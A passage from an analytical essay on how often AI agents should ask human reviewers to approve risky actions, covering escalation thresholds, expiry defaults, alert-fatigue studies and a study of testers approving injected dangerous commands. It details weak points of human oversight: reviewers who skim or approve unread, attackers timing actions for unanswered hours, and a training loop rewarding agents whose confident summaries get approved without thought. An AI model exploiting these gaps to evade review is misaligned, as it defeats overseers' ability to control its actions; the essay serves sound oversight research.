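Expiry keeps the queue short even when there are far too many requests. Every answered request has waited less than half an hour, so an operator who checks only those waiting times will not notice the shortage of reviewer time. Chance, rather than low risk, also determines which requests expire. If the agent goes ahead whenever a request expires, sending 165 requests a day stops about 4.9 incidents, while sending only the riskiest 77 stops about 6.6.

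Deadlines also change the best order. If the reviewer has time for every request, taking the nearest deadline first is the safest way to meet them all. If some requests must expire, the reviewer should prioritize those that would do the most harm per minute of review if left unanswered. That harm depends on what the system does when time runs out.

### Stop or proceed?

Suppose an agent has asked about a database migration that has a 20% risk of going wrong, and the deadline passes without an answer. Stopping a harmless migration loses 10 units, and stopping a faulty one loses nothing. Running a faulty one takes 20 units of work to undo if there is a backup, and does 100 units of damage if there isn't.

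| | Expected loss if it proceeds | Expected loss if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| With a backup (reversible) | 4 | 8 |
| Without a backup (irreversible) | 20 | 8 |

The agent should proceed in the first case and stop in the second. If B is again the loss from blocking a harmless action, proceeding is better when the risk is below B / (L + B), which is 33% with a backup and 9% without. An agent that can make a backup for 1 unit should do so and then proceed, for an expected loss of 5 units.

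*SARC*'s rule that the system must refuse whenever nobody answers is therefore too strict for some reversible actions. The rule is easier to justify for irreversible actions when refusing only delays them, as it often does. At a risk of 5%, running the migration without a backup loses 5 units on average, and stopping it loses 9.5. If the agent can instead hold the migration until the morning at a loss of 1 unit, and the reviewer's attention then adds 2.5, the total loss is only 3.5 units.

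### How the default changes the threshold for asking

The default also affects whether the system should ask at all. Let r be the probability that the reviewer answers in time, and assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that waiting itself does no harm.

If the action proceeds when nobody answers, an unanswered request has the same result as not asking. Only answered requests matter, so the threshold stays at (c + a) / L, or 2.5% in the running example, whatever the value of r. If the action stops instead, every request carries a risk of blocking harmless work, and the system should ask only when

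q × L ≥ r × (c + a) + (1 − r) × (1 − q) × B.

| Chance of an answer in time | Threshold if the default is to proceed | Threshold if the default is to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 8.5% |

The cautious default can therefore lead a system that minimises expected loss to act more often without asking. With a 50% chance of an answer, asking about an action with a 3% risk loses 6.1 units on average, while acting alone loses 3. Holding the action until the morning largely avoids this problem, because the threshold for asking is then 3.4% even if the chance of an answer in time is only 10%.

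If waiting makes the outcome worse, the threshold for asking is higher when the reviewer is slow, under either default. The Friday agents likewise asked in fewer situations as the expected response time grew, and did not ask at all once it was long enough.

Proceeding by default when no one answers also allows an attacker to time a dangerous action for the middle of the night. Expected losses calculated for normal conditions do not include this risk. For irreversible actions that software can recognise in advance, an operator can prevent this by requiring the system to wait until someone answers, however low the estimated risk.

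## How does the number of requests change the reviewer?

The calculations so far use a fixed catch rate, but alert fatigue can lower that rate when a system asks for review too often. The term "alert fatigue" covers at least four effects with different causes.

| Effect | Cause | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Most requests turn out to be pointless | Higher precision |
| Decline over time | A long session without a break | Breaks and shorter shifts |
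| Overload | Too many requests, or too much other information, at once | Fewer requests at a time |
| Missing rare targets | Incidents make up a tiny share of what the reviewer sees | Higher precision |

A higher escalation threshold reduces the number of requests and raises their precision, so it should help with most of these problems. It does little for a reviewer who is tired after seven hours of work.

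### Distrust after false alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

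Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The advantage of answering every alarm is even larger if a missed alarm does much more harm than an unnecessary response.

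At a threshold of 1%, about 5% of the requests in the running example concern incidents. A reviewer who matched that rate by opening a random 5% of requests would read about eight of the 165 sent each day. In a five-day week, the reviewer would see about two of the roughly 42 incidents sent. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms this unreliable, so this example only shows how much damage matching could do.

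False alarms can also slow people down when they do respond. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and in 40 of them the gauge showed a fault. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect spoken alarm. A third group's alarm announced every fault but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. The two imperfect alarms were therefore wrong equally often, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

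| Alarm | Sensitivity to faults (d′) | Average time to report a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

The students with false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They still agreed with the alarm on 93% of real faults, so they were not ignoring it. But they took longer, probably because they checked the gauge before answering, and they agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

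Dixon and colleagues tested a distinction between *compliance* (acting when an alarm sounds) and *reliance* (trusting it when it is silent). In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. The alarm with 32 false alarms never missed a fault, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet even before any alarm or fault occurred, they controlled the joystick worse than the group with no alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. One explanation the researchers offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop trusting the device in general. The result needs confirmation because each group had about eight students. If the same thing happens with AI agents, pointless requests could lead people to watch an agent even when it isn't asking for review, which would use up the time that escalation was meant to save.

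### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

The effect can be hard to find outside the laboratory. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five facilities that warned controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft did not come closer than the required distance more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

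That last detail makes the result less reassuring for AI agents. A controller watches the radar anyway, so the alert is only a backup, whereas a reviewer may not know about a risky command until the request arrives. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a moderate effect. And a false-alert rate of 47% is low compared with the running example, where 95% of requests are pointless, or with some other alerts in air traffic control. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. In West African upper airspace, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*.

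Some also argue that people who ignore unreliable alarms are using their time well, not suffering from fatigue. Suppose one permission prompt in 10,000 would cause damage that takes a working day to repair. Careful reading then saves an average of just under three seconds per prompt, which is less time than the reading takes, so a developer who approves such prompts unread is making a sensible choice. If the damage would take a working year to repair, careful reading saves about 12 minutes per prompt, and approving them unread is reckless.

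The answer also depends on who suffers the loss. In the running example, a review at 5% precision prevents an average loss of 5 units and costs 1 unit, so the company should want every request read. But if the reviewer feels only a tenth of any loss, the review is worth half a unit to them and still takes five minutes. Rest would not change that reviewer's behaviour, but making them answerable for missed incidents might.

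The two explanations predict different behaviour. A reviewer who has sensibly stopped reading useless requests should start again once the requests improve, and should still notice an unusual one. An exhausted reviewer will miss both the improvement and the unusual request. Most field evidence does not distinguish between the explanations. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some hospital staff ignored the alarms or turned them off, which either explanation could account for. But in interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because the staff had stopped relying on them.

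### Too many requests at once

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from gradual loss of interest. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

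| Difference between clinicians | Associated change in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeated reminders higher by 5 percentage points | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | No clear change |

If the first relationship is causal, sending more reminders can reduce the total number accepted. Going from three reminders per visit to four would add a third more reminders but lower the acceptance rate by 30%, so clinicians would accept about 7% fewer overall. The typical clinician already received 3.2 per visit.

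The study cannot show that more reminders cause lower acceptance, because it compares clinicians without changing what they saw. Clinicians who received more reminders may have received less useful ones. Acceptance also doesn't measure how many problems clinicians catch, since overriding a reminder is often the right decision. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted *more* reminders, which contradicts a simple overload explanation, though the reasons are unclear.

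The study suggests that the number of alerts within a single task matters more than the total amount of work, which is another reason for an agent to combine related questions into one request. The number of visits had no effect, but the study compared whole years, so a clinician who was rushed every Monday could look the same as one with a steady load. Busy people may therefore still review less well than idle ones.

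Repeated requests are the easiest part to fix. About a quarter of the reminders, and nearly a third of the drug warnings, had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. An agent repeats requests in the same way when it asks again about a command its user has just approved. The software could save the answer and reuse it, as long as it checks that the new command would affect the same files.

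### Long sessions

In experiments that began during the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*, and it can occur even without false alarms.

Findings from vigilance experiments may not apply directly to reviewing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those experiments looked for signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A review request also stays on the screen, so a momentary lapse delays the reviewer by a few seconds, and they miss the incident only if they answer before their attention returns.

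People can also lose interest in an alert over weeks or months, though the evidence conflicts. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, each in use for at least six months, and found no steady fall in acceptance among 46 clinicians. But they cite an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for clinical trials. The response rate in that study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may tire more easily of requests to recruit for someone else's research than of reminders about their own patients.

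### Incidents that rarely appear

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images of overlapping objects, a task loosely similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided much more quickly that an image contained none.

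In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed, without the extra key | Missed, with the extra key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
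| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people could correct most of the extra misses. Their statistical test found no remaining effect of rarity, but with ten people per group it could easily have missed one, and the miss rate with the extra key still rose from 4% to 10%. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the chance to correct an answer did not remove the effect. Even so, the idea is easy to apply. An agent could wait a few seconds after approval before acting, so that the reviewer can cancel.

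Doctors also seem to be affected. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

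Known remedies for missing rare targets are weak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only one increased the number of rare targets people found, and it also increased false alarms. It gave people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right.

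How easily a reviewer catches incidents depends on how common they are among the requests, not among all the agent's actions. In the running example, incidents make up 1% of requests if the agent asks about everything, about 5% at a threshold of 1%, and about 9% at a threshold of 2.5%. Escalation therefore makes incidents easier to catch by removing most of the harmless cases around them, and a higher threshold removes more of those cases.

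The size of this effect is uncertain because the reviewer in the running example spends five minutes on each request, whereas people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment looked at 1,400 images and spent less than three seconds on each. The experiments are a better model of a developer who approves dozens of short commands an hour.

One kind of incident can also be rare even when incidents in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has learned to recognise dangerous deletions may likewise overlook the first command that sends a password to an outside server.

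### What happens when people approve an agent's commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic's earlier account of the automatic check gave a figure of 93%. If the agent in the running example asked about every action, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so neither figure alone shows that people are careless.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. People evidently still read some of what the agent shows them. But users may reject a safe plan because they dislike it, so the gap partly reflects their preferences and not only how carefully they review.

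Many users themselves also reduce the number of requests. Anthropic found that 62% of them had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. A system that asks too often can therefore end up with no reviewer, a possibility that none of the experiments with alarms allowed for.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands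 to its automatic check.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automatic check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. With reviewers like these, having a person review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

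Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout. The drop in the testers' rate looks like alert fatigue, but it may have another cause, because Anthropic does not report randomizing the length of a session or the position of the dangerous command.

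Suppose nobody gets tired, but careful testers stop 29% of dangerous commands and careless ones stop 5%. If equal numbers of both meet the command early, the early rate is 17%. If careful testers never reach 50 prompts, perhaps because they read each one and run out of time, the late rate is 5%. The same pattern would appear even though no tester changed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether the same person got worse. An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same number of prompts and randomly choosing beforehand where the dangerous one appears.

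Even if the decline is real, testers were already letting through about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, far more than rarity caused in the visual search experiments. Fewer prompts might bring the catch rate back from 5% to 17%, but raising it further would take something else. The testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or may never have thought of reading them as part of the task.

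The setting could also have lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the environment was safe. They had less reason to check commands than developers working on their own projects. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so the setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction.

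Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures in the announcement that made the automatic check the default. An outside company recorded the answers, which makes a false count less likely, but Anthropic's choice of commands and setting could still have favoured the check. The check stopped 89% of these commands, compared with 83% of the real actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Anthropic does not say how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so readers cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity and compare it with that of the students in Dixon's experiment.

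Evidence from real work suggests the same thing but has its own limitations. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which people approved the commands, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automatic check. But users chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, the sessions with manual approval will include more dangerous work.

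An operator should therefore not assume that every reviewer has the 13.6% catch rate. That figure describes people who approve a stream of short prompts while trying to get something else done. In its earlier account, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression". A reviewer with five minutes and no other task is closer to that person than to the testers, but an operator would have to measure the difference.

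### Losing the ability to review

A reviewer can also lose the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake, and unlike tiredness, this loss does not pass after a rest. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this happens to people who oversee AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the *irony of automation*, the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and so the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails.

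They report no new experiment but cite research that links regular use of AI to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. They worry most about beginners, who may never acquire the skill. They also cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the plan leaves out a dangerous step.

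Much of this evidence is about people who hand over tasks such as writing an essay, rather than people who review work, so it better supports the claim that skills fade without practice than the claim that reviewing weakens them. A reviewer who investigates each request may learn from it. If so, fewer requests leave reviewers fresher and less distrustful, but also less familiar with what the agent does. A reviewer who sees two requests a week may have to relearn the system each time, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

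They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a longer plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are reasons why adaptation may be harder, but they don't show that it fails. Only studies that follow the same reviewers for months could show that.

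Mitchell and colleagues' other main concern is that poor reviewing could change the agent. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by how often users approve of what they do. If tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, training on those approvals rewards confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thought. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as evidence that an action was right. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility that nobody has measured. If it occurs, the approval rate will rise as reviewing gets worse, and an operator who takes approvals as proof of safety will conclude that the agent needs less review.

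## How does alert fatigue move the best threshold?

If each request makes the reviewer a little less attentive, one more request raises the chance that the reviewer will mishandle incidents the system has already escalated. A threshold set without accounting for this effect produces too many requests.

### The loss from dulled attention

Let n be the number of reviews a day, h(n) the catch rate at that volume, and S the number of incidents among the escalated actions. One more request, about an action with risk q, prevents an expected loss of q × h(n) × L. It costs c, and it also lowers the catch rate by a small amount, d, so on average d × S more incidents get past the reviewer. The system should therefore ask when

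q × h(n) × L ≥ c + d × S × L.

The last term is another price of attention, which comes from fatigue instead of a queue.

Suppose that h(n) = 0.95 − 0.005n in the running example. A reviewer with almost nothing to do catches 95% of incidents, and each additional review per day lowers that rate by half a percentage point. The table leaves out losses from delay.

| Requests a day | Threshold | Incidents escalated | Catch rate | Incidents caught | Reviews and missed incidents, units a day |
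|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2% | 4.4 | 85% | 3.7 | 646 |
| 30 | 6.4% | 5.2 | 80% | 4.1 | 617 |
| 39 | 5.0% | 5.7 | 75.5% | 4.3 | 610 |
| 50 | 4.0% | 6.2 | 70% | 4.3 | 618 |
| 77 | 2.5% | 7.0 | 56.5% | 4.0 | 681 |
| 96 | 2.0% | 7.4 | 47% | 3.5 | 746 |

The best volume is about 39 requests a day, which takes the reviewer a little over three hours. At that volume, one more request does 2.8 units of damage to the other reviews and takes 1 unit to review, for a total of 3.8. With a catch rate of 75.5%, it is worth sending only if the risk is at least 3.8 / 75.5, or 5%. Going from 39 requests to 77 puts 1.3 more incidents in front of the reviewer, but the reviewer stops 0.3 fewer.

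The operator does not have to find the best volume exactly, because any volume between 30 and 50 loses at most 8 units a day more than the best one.

An operator who measured the catch rate and put it into the break-even formula would not find the best threshold. At 39 requests a day, the operator would measure a catch rate of 75.5%, calculate a threshold of 1.3%, and end up with about 134 requests a day. The operator also needs to know how fast the catch rate falls as requests are added.

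The queue hardly matters at this volume. Utilisation is 41%, the average wait is under four minutes, and one more request adds about nine minutes of waiting in total. At the earlier rate of 0.75 units an hour, that delay loses about 0.1 units, compared with 2.8 from fatigue.

The catch rate in the formula is an average over the day. A reviewer who started each morning at 95% and lost one percentage point with every review would have the same average. Each request would then lower the catch rate only for later reviews that day, so early requests would do more harm than late ones. With 39 requests a day, an extra request at the start of the day is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 7%. By the end of the day that cutoff is under 2%, even though the reviewer is catching only 56% of incidents. A threshold that starts high and falls during the day should therefore do somewhat better than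 a constant 5%, provided the reviewer recovers overnight.

### How much depends on the curve

The straight line and its slope are assumptions. The closest published model, in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), is based on a similar one. Turan labelled 125 actions of coding agents as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block, and had a language model score their risk. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity. After that, its accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating 64% of the actions let 42% of the risky ones through, while escalating all of them let 57% through.

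Turan says that this result follows from the assumed decline, and he knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. His best escalation rates, 64% to 72%, are far above the 4% in the running example because two-thirds of the actions in his study were risky, compared with one in a hundred in the example.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate an expert whose accuracy improves during a warm-up of a few cases, holds steady for a while, then declines along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. During the warm-up, d is negative because an extra request makes the reviewer more accurate on the next one. In one 100-case example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after two or three cases, and falls fastest around the fiftieth, towards a minimum of 50%.

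The next table applies these curves to the running example, with requests in random order. The last two columns show how much an operator would lose each day by choosing 39 or 77 requests instead of the best volume for that curve.

| How the catch rate falls | Best number of requests | Threshold | Extra loss at 39 | Extra loss at 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.25 points per daily review | 60 | 3.3% | 17 | 8 |
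| Straight line, 0.5 points | 39 | 5.0% | 0 | 70 |
| Straight line, 1 point | 24 | 8.0% | 34 | 263 |
| Turan, capacity 10 | 30 | 6.4% | 11 | 136 |
| Turan, capacity 25 | 41 | 4.8% | 0 | 109 |
| Turan, capacity 50 | 61 | 3.2% | 53 | 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues, example | 55 | 3.6% | 17 | 19 |

The best volume is below the reviewer's capacity of 96 in every row, but the best threshold ranges from 3.2% to 8%. An operator who doesn't know the curve is safer making too few requests than too many, because the worst loss is 53 units in the column for 39 and 263 units in the column for 77.

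There is only limited real-world evidence about the slope. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later. That drop is proportionally much steeper than the line in the running example, though part of it may reflect which testers had long sessions.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They therefore raised more false alarms, but the figure doesn't show whether they missed more cancers. In the running example, the same drop would raise f, the chance of blocking a harmless action, from 17% to 28%. If each wrong block costs 10 units, the threshold for a reviewer who misses nothing rises from 2.7% to 3.7%, so tiredness can raise the threshold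 even when the catch rate doesn't fall.

Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple photographs fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although they had passed the attention checks. Because these nine were picked out for getting worse, they do not show how common the problem is, and some may have got worse by chance.

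A system could avoid guessing the curve by tracking the reviewer. The method of Zhang and colleagues counts the cases the person has handled and learns a policy for the whole session. It was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's performance is constant, but it was tested only on simulated experts whose curves came from the same family it had trained on. Mou and colleagues instead estimate the expert's current reliability from recent right and wrong answers, without assuming a shape for the curve. However, someone has to check those answers, and the system gets answers only for the cases it hands over. If it stops handing over cases because the reviewer seems tired, its estimate stays the same even after the reviewer recovers.

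### When inattention sustains itself

Reviewers' attention may depend more on precision than on volume. Reviewers do not see the true precision, because they learn of an incident only if they catch it. If one request in ten involves an incident, a reviewer who catches 20% of incidents will find one in every 50 requests, and may conclude that the requests aren't worth reading.

Suppose a reviewer reads carefully and catches 90% of incidents as long as at least one request in 20 is a real incident. Otherwise the reviewer skims and catches 20%.

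| Threshold | True precision | Incidents found by careful reading | Incidents found by skimming | Which habit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.6% of requests | 1.0% | Skimming |
| 5% | 15% | 13% | 2.9% | Either |
| 12% | 26% | 23% | 5.2% | Careful reading |

At a threshold of 5%, careful reviewers stay careful because they keep finding incidents, while reviewers who skim keep skimming because they find almost none. Two companies with the same agent and threshold and equally able reviewers could therefore get different results, with one stopping 5.1 incidents a day and the other 1.1.

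A small increase in the threshold does not help the second company. If it goes from 5% to 8%, a skimming reviewer still finds incidents in only 4% of requests. The company has to raise the threshold to about 12%, which means 15 requests a day, and keep it there until the reviewer reads carefully again. Then it can return to 5%. The company that already has a careful reviewer never needs to do this, so the right threshold depends on the reviewer's current habits as well as on the costs.

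A day with unusually few incidents could also lead a careful reviewer to start skimming. If reviewers judged by a single day's results, the share of requests in which they found an incident would fall below one in 20 by chance alone on about 4% of days at 39 requests a day, and on about 12% of days at 77.

Real reviewers don't switch habits at a sharp limit. If their attention changes gradually with what they find, they may have only one stable habit, an intermediate one. But experiments on rare targets support the idea that expectations drive detection. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, the benefit of short bursts of frequent targets with feedback lasted after targets became rare again. In other work, researchers falsely told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses, and detection improved. Both manipulations raised how often people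 expected a target. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about images of skin lesions, also reports lasting effects of prevalence and feedback.

When targets are scarce, people sometimes become readier to call something a target, rather than missing more of them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites other experiments that found this, and reports that feedback after each answer can affect which way the bias goes. A reviewer who is too ready to see harm would block too many harmless actions.

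### Rarer incidents push the threshold both ways

The first escalation rule did not depend on the base rate. With fatigue, the rule depends on it through S, because a loss of attention does less harm when fewer incidents are sent to the reviewer.

Suppose the base rate in the running example falls from 1% to 0.1% and the catch rate still follows 0.95 − 0.005n. The best volume drops from 39 requests a day to 11, which contain an average of 0.4 incidents. One more request now does 0.2 units of damage to the others instead of 2.8, so the escalation threshold falls from 5% to 1.3%. The evidence threshold rises, though, from a likelihood ratio of about 5 to about 13, because harmless actions are a thousand times more common than incidents instead of a hundred times.

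Vigilance pushes the best threshold in the opposite direction, since people tend to miss what they rarely see. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites Sawyer and Hancock's finding that people's ability to detect malicious emails declines roughly logarithmically as those emails become rarer, which means the detection rate drops by about the same number of percentage points each time they become ten times rarer.

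In this example, the first effect is stronger unless vigilance collapses. If rarity cut the starting catch rate from 95% to 50%, the best threshold would be 2.4%, still less than half of the original 5%. The threshold would return to 5% only if the starting catch rate fell to about 22%.

A reviewer who switches between reading and skimming could collapse in this way. At a threshold of 1.3%, only 3.4% of requests concern incidents, which is too few to keep a careful reviewer careful. That share must be at least 5.6% to keep the reviewer attentive, which requires a threshold of about 2.4% and only five requests a day. A reviewer reading those five carefully would stop about 0.25 incidents a day, compared with 0.08 for one skimming 11 requests.

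### An alarm tuned for the team

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed that the best cut-off for an alarm alone is not the best one for the alarm and its operator together. Their argument applied to factories, cockpits and control rooms, and they modelled the alarm and operator as two noisy detectors whose errors are partly correlated. Designers usually choose the cut-off that gives the alarm itself the best detection and false-alarm rates, but adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains. In the running example, the best threshold for the system alone would send 165 requests a day, whereas the system and its reviewer together do best with 39.

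The correlation matters because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the system, as Anthropic's testers tended to, adds little.

Later experiments confirm that the alarm's own accuracy is a poor guide to how well the team will do, but their results conflict on which way to move the cut-off. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. Each of the two experiments had 12 pilots and an alarm that was right 75% of the time.

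| | Equal errors | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm's misses and false alarms, per 80 aircraft | 10 and 10 | 4 and 16 |
| Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error in the joystick task | 274 | 245 |

The pilots did better at both tasks with the alarm that gave more false warnings, which conflicts with Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms did more damage than misses. The result appears to support a lower threshold, but Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending it to systems where incidents are so rare that precision falls well below 50%. About half of the aircraft in their study were real conflicts, and even the alarm with more false warnings had a precision of about 70%. Wickens and Colcombe also could not fully explain why sensitivity improved so much. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, and the second alarm was slightly more sensitive.

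Reviewers may also fail to take full advantage of a better threshold. When the threshold in the running example rises from 1% to 5%, a request becomes about three times as likely to concern an incident, so the reviewer should be more willing to block the action. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research in which people shifted their standards in the direction an alarm suggested, but not far enough. An operator who raises the threshold should tell reviewers how often requests now concern incidents.

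### Ways to spare attention without raising the threshold

Combining requests can stop more incidents than dropping some of them. Suppose the system sends the 77 riskiest actions in pairs, and a pair tires the reviewer no more than a single request. The catch rate then stays near 76%, and the reviewer stops about 5.3 incidents a day, compared with 4.3 at the best threshold for single requests. If a pair is as tiring as two single requests, pairing has no benefit.

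Reviewing two unrelated commands together is probably twice the work of reviewing one, so the gain from grouping actions depends on whether they are related. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes two systems, ACE and Devin, in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. It also says that plans give the reviewer more information than the usual prompt, which shows a raw command on a single line. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is consistent with this, but no comparison has shown that people catch more incidents in plans than in the same steps shown separately.

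Sharing requests between two people helps if fatigue comes from volume. If each reviewer's catch rate depends only on their own reviews, two people who split the requests have a joint catch rate of 0.95 − 0.0025n, which is the first row of the table of curves. The best threshold falls to 3.3%, the pair stops 5.2 incidents a day instead of 4.3, and the daily loss falls from 610 units to 538. The loss counts only the time they spend on reviews, so it assumes both have other useful work to do. If fatigue comes from low precision, the second reviewer will lose interest for the same reason as the first.

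It is unclear how often reviewers should rotate. CASRA (2018), a research centre for airport security, cites a study in which X-ray screeners' performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high, but said it was unclear how performance changes over a full hour. The ten-minute figure can't be applied to AI review, because a screener may see many bags in the time a reviewer spends on one request. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating the people who oversee AI agents and separating roles so that reviewers don't benefit from approving requests, but they have not tested either proposal.

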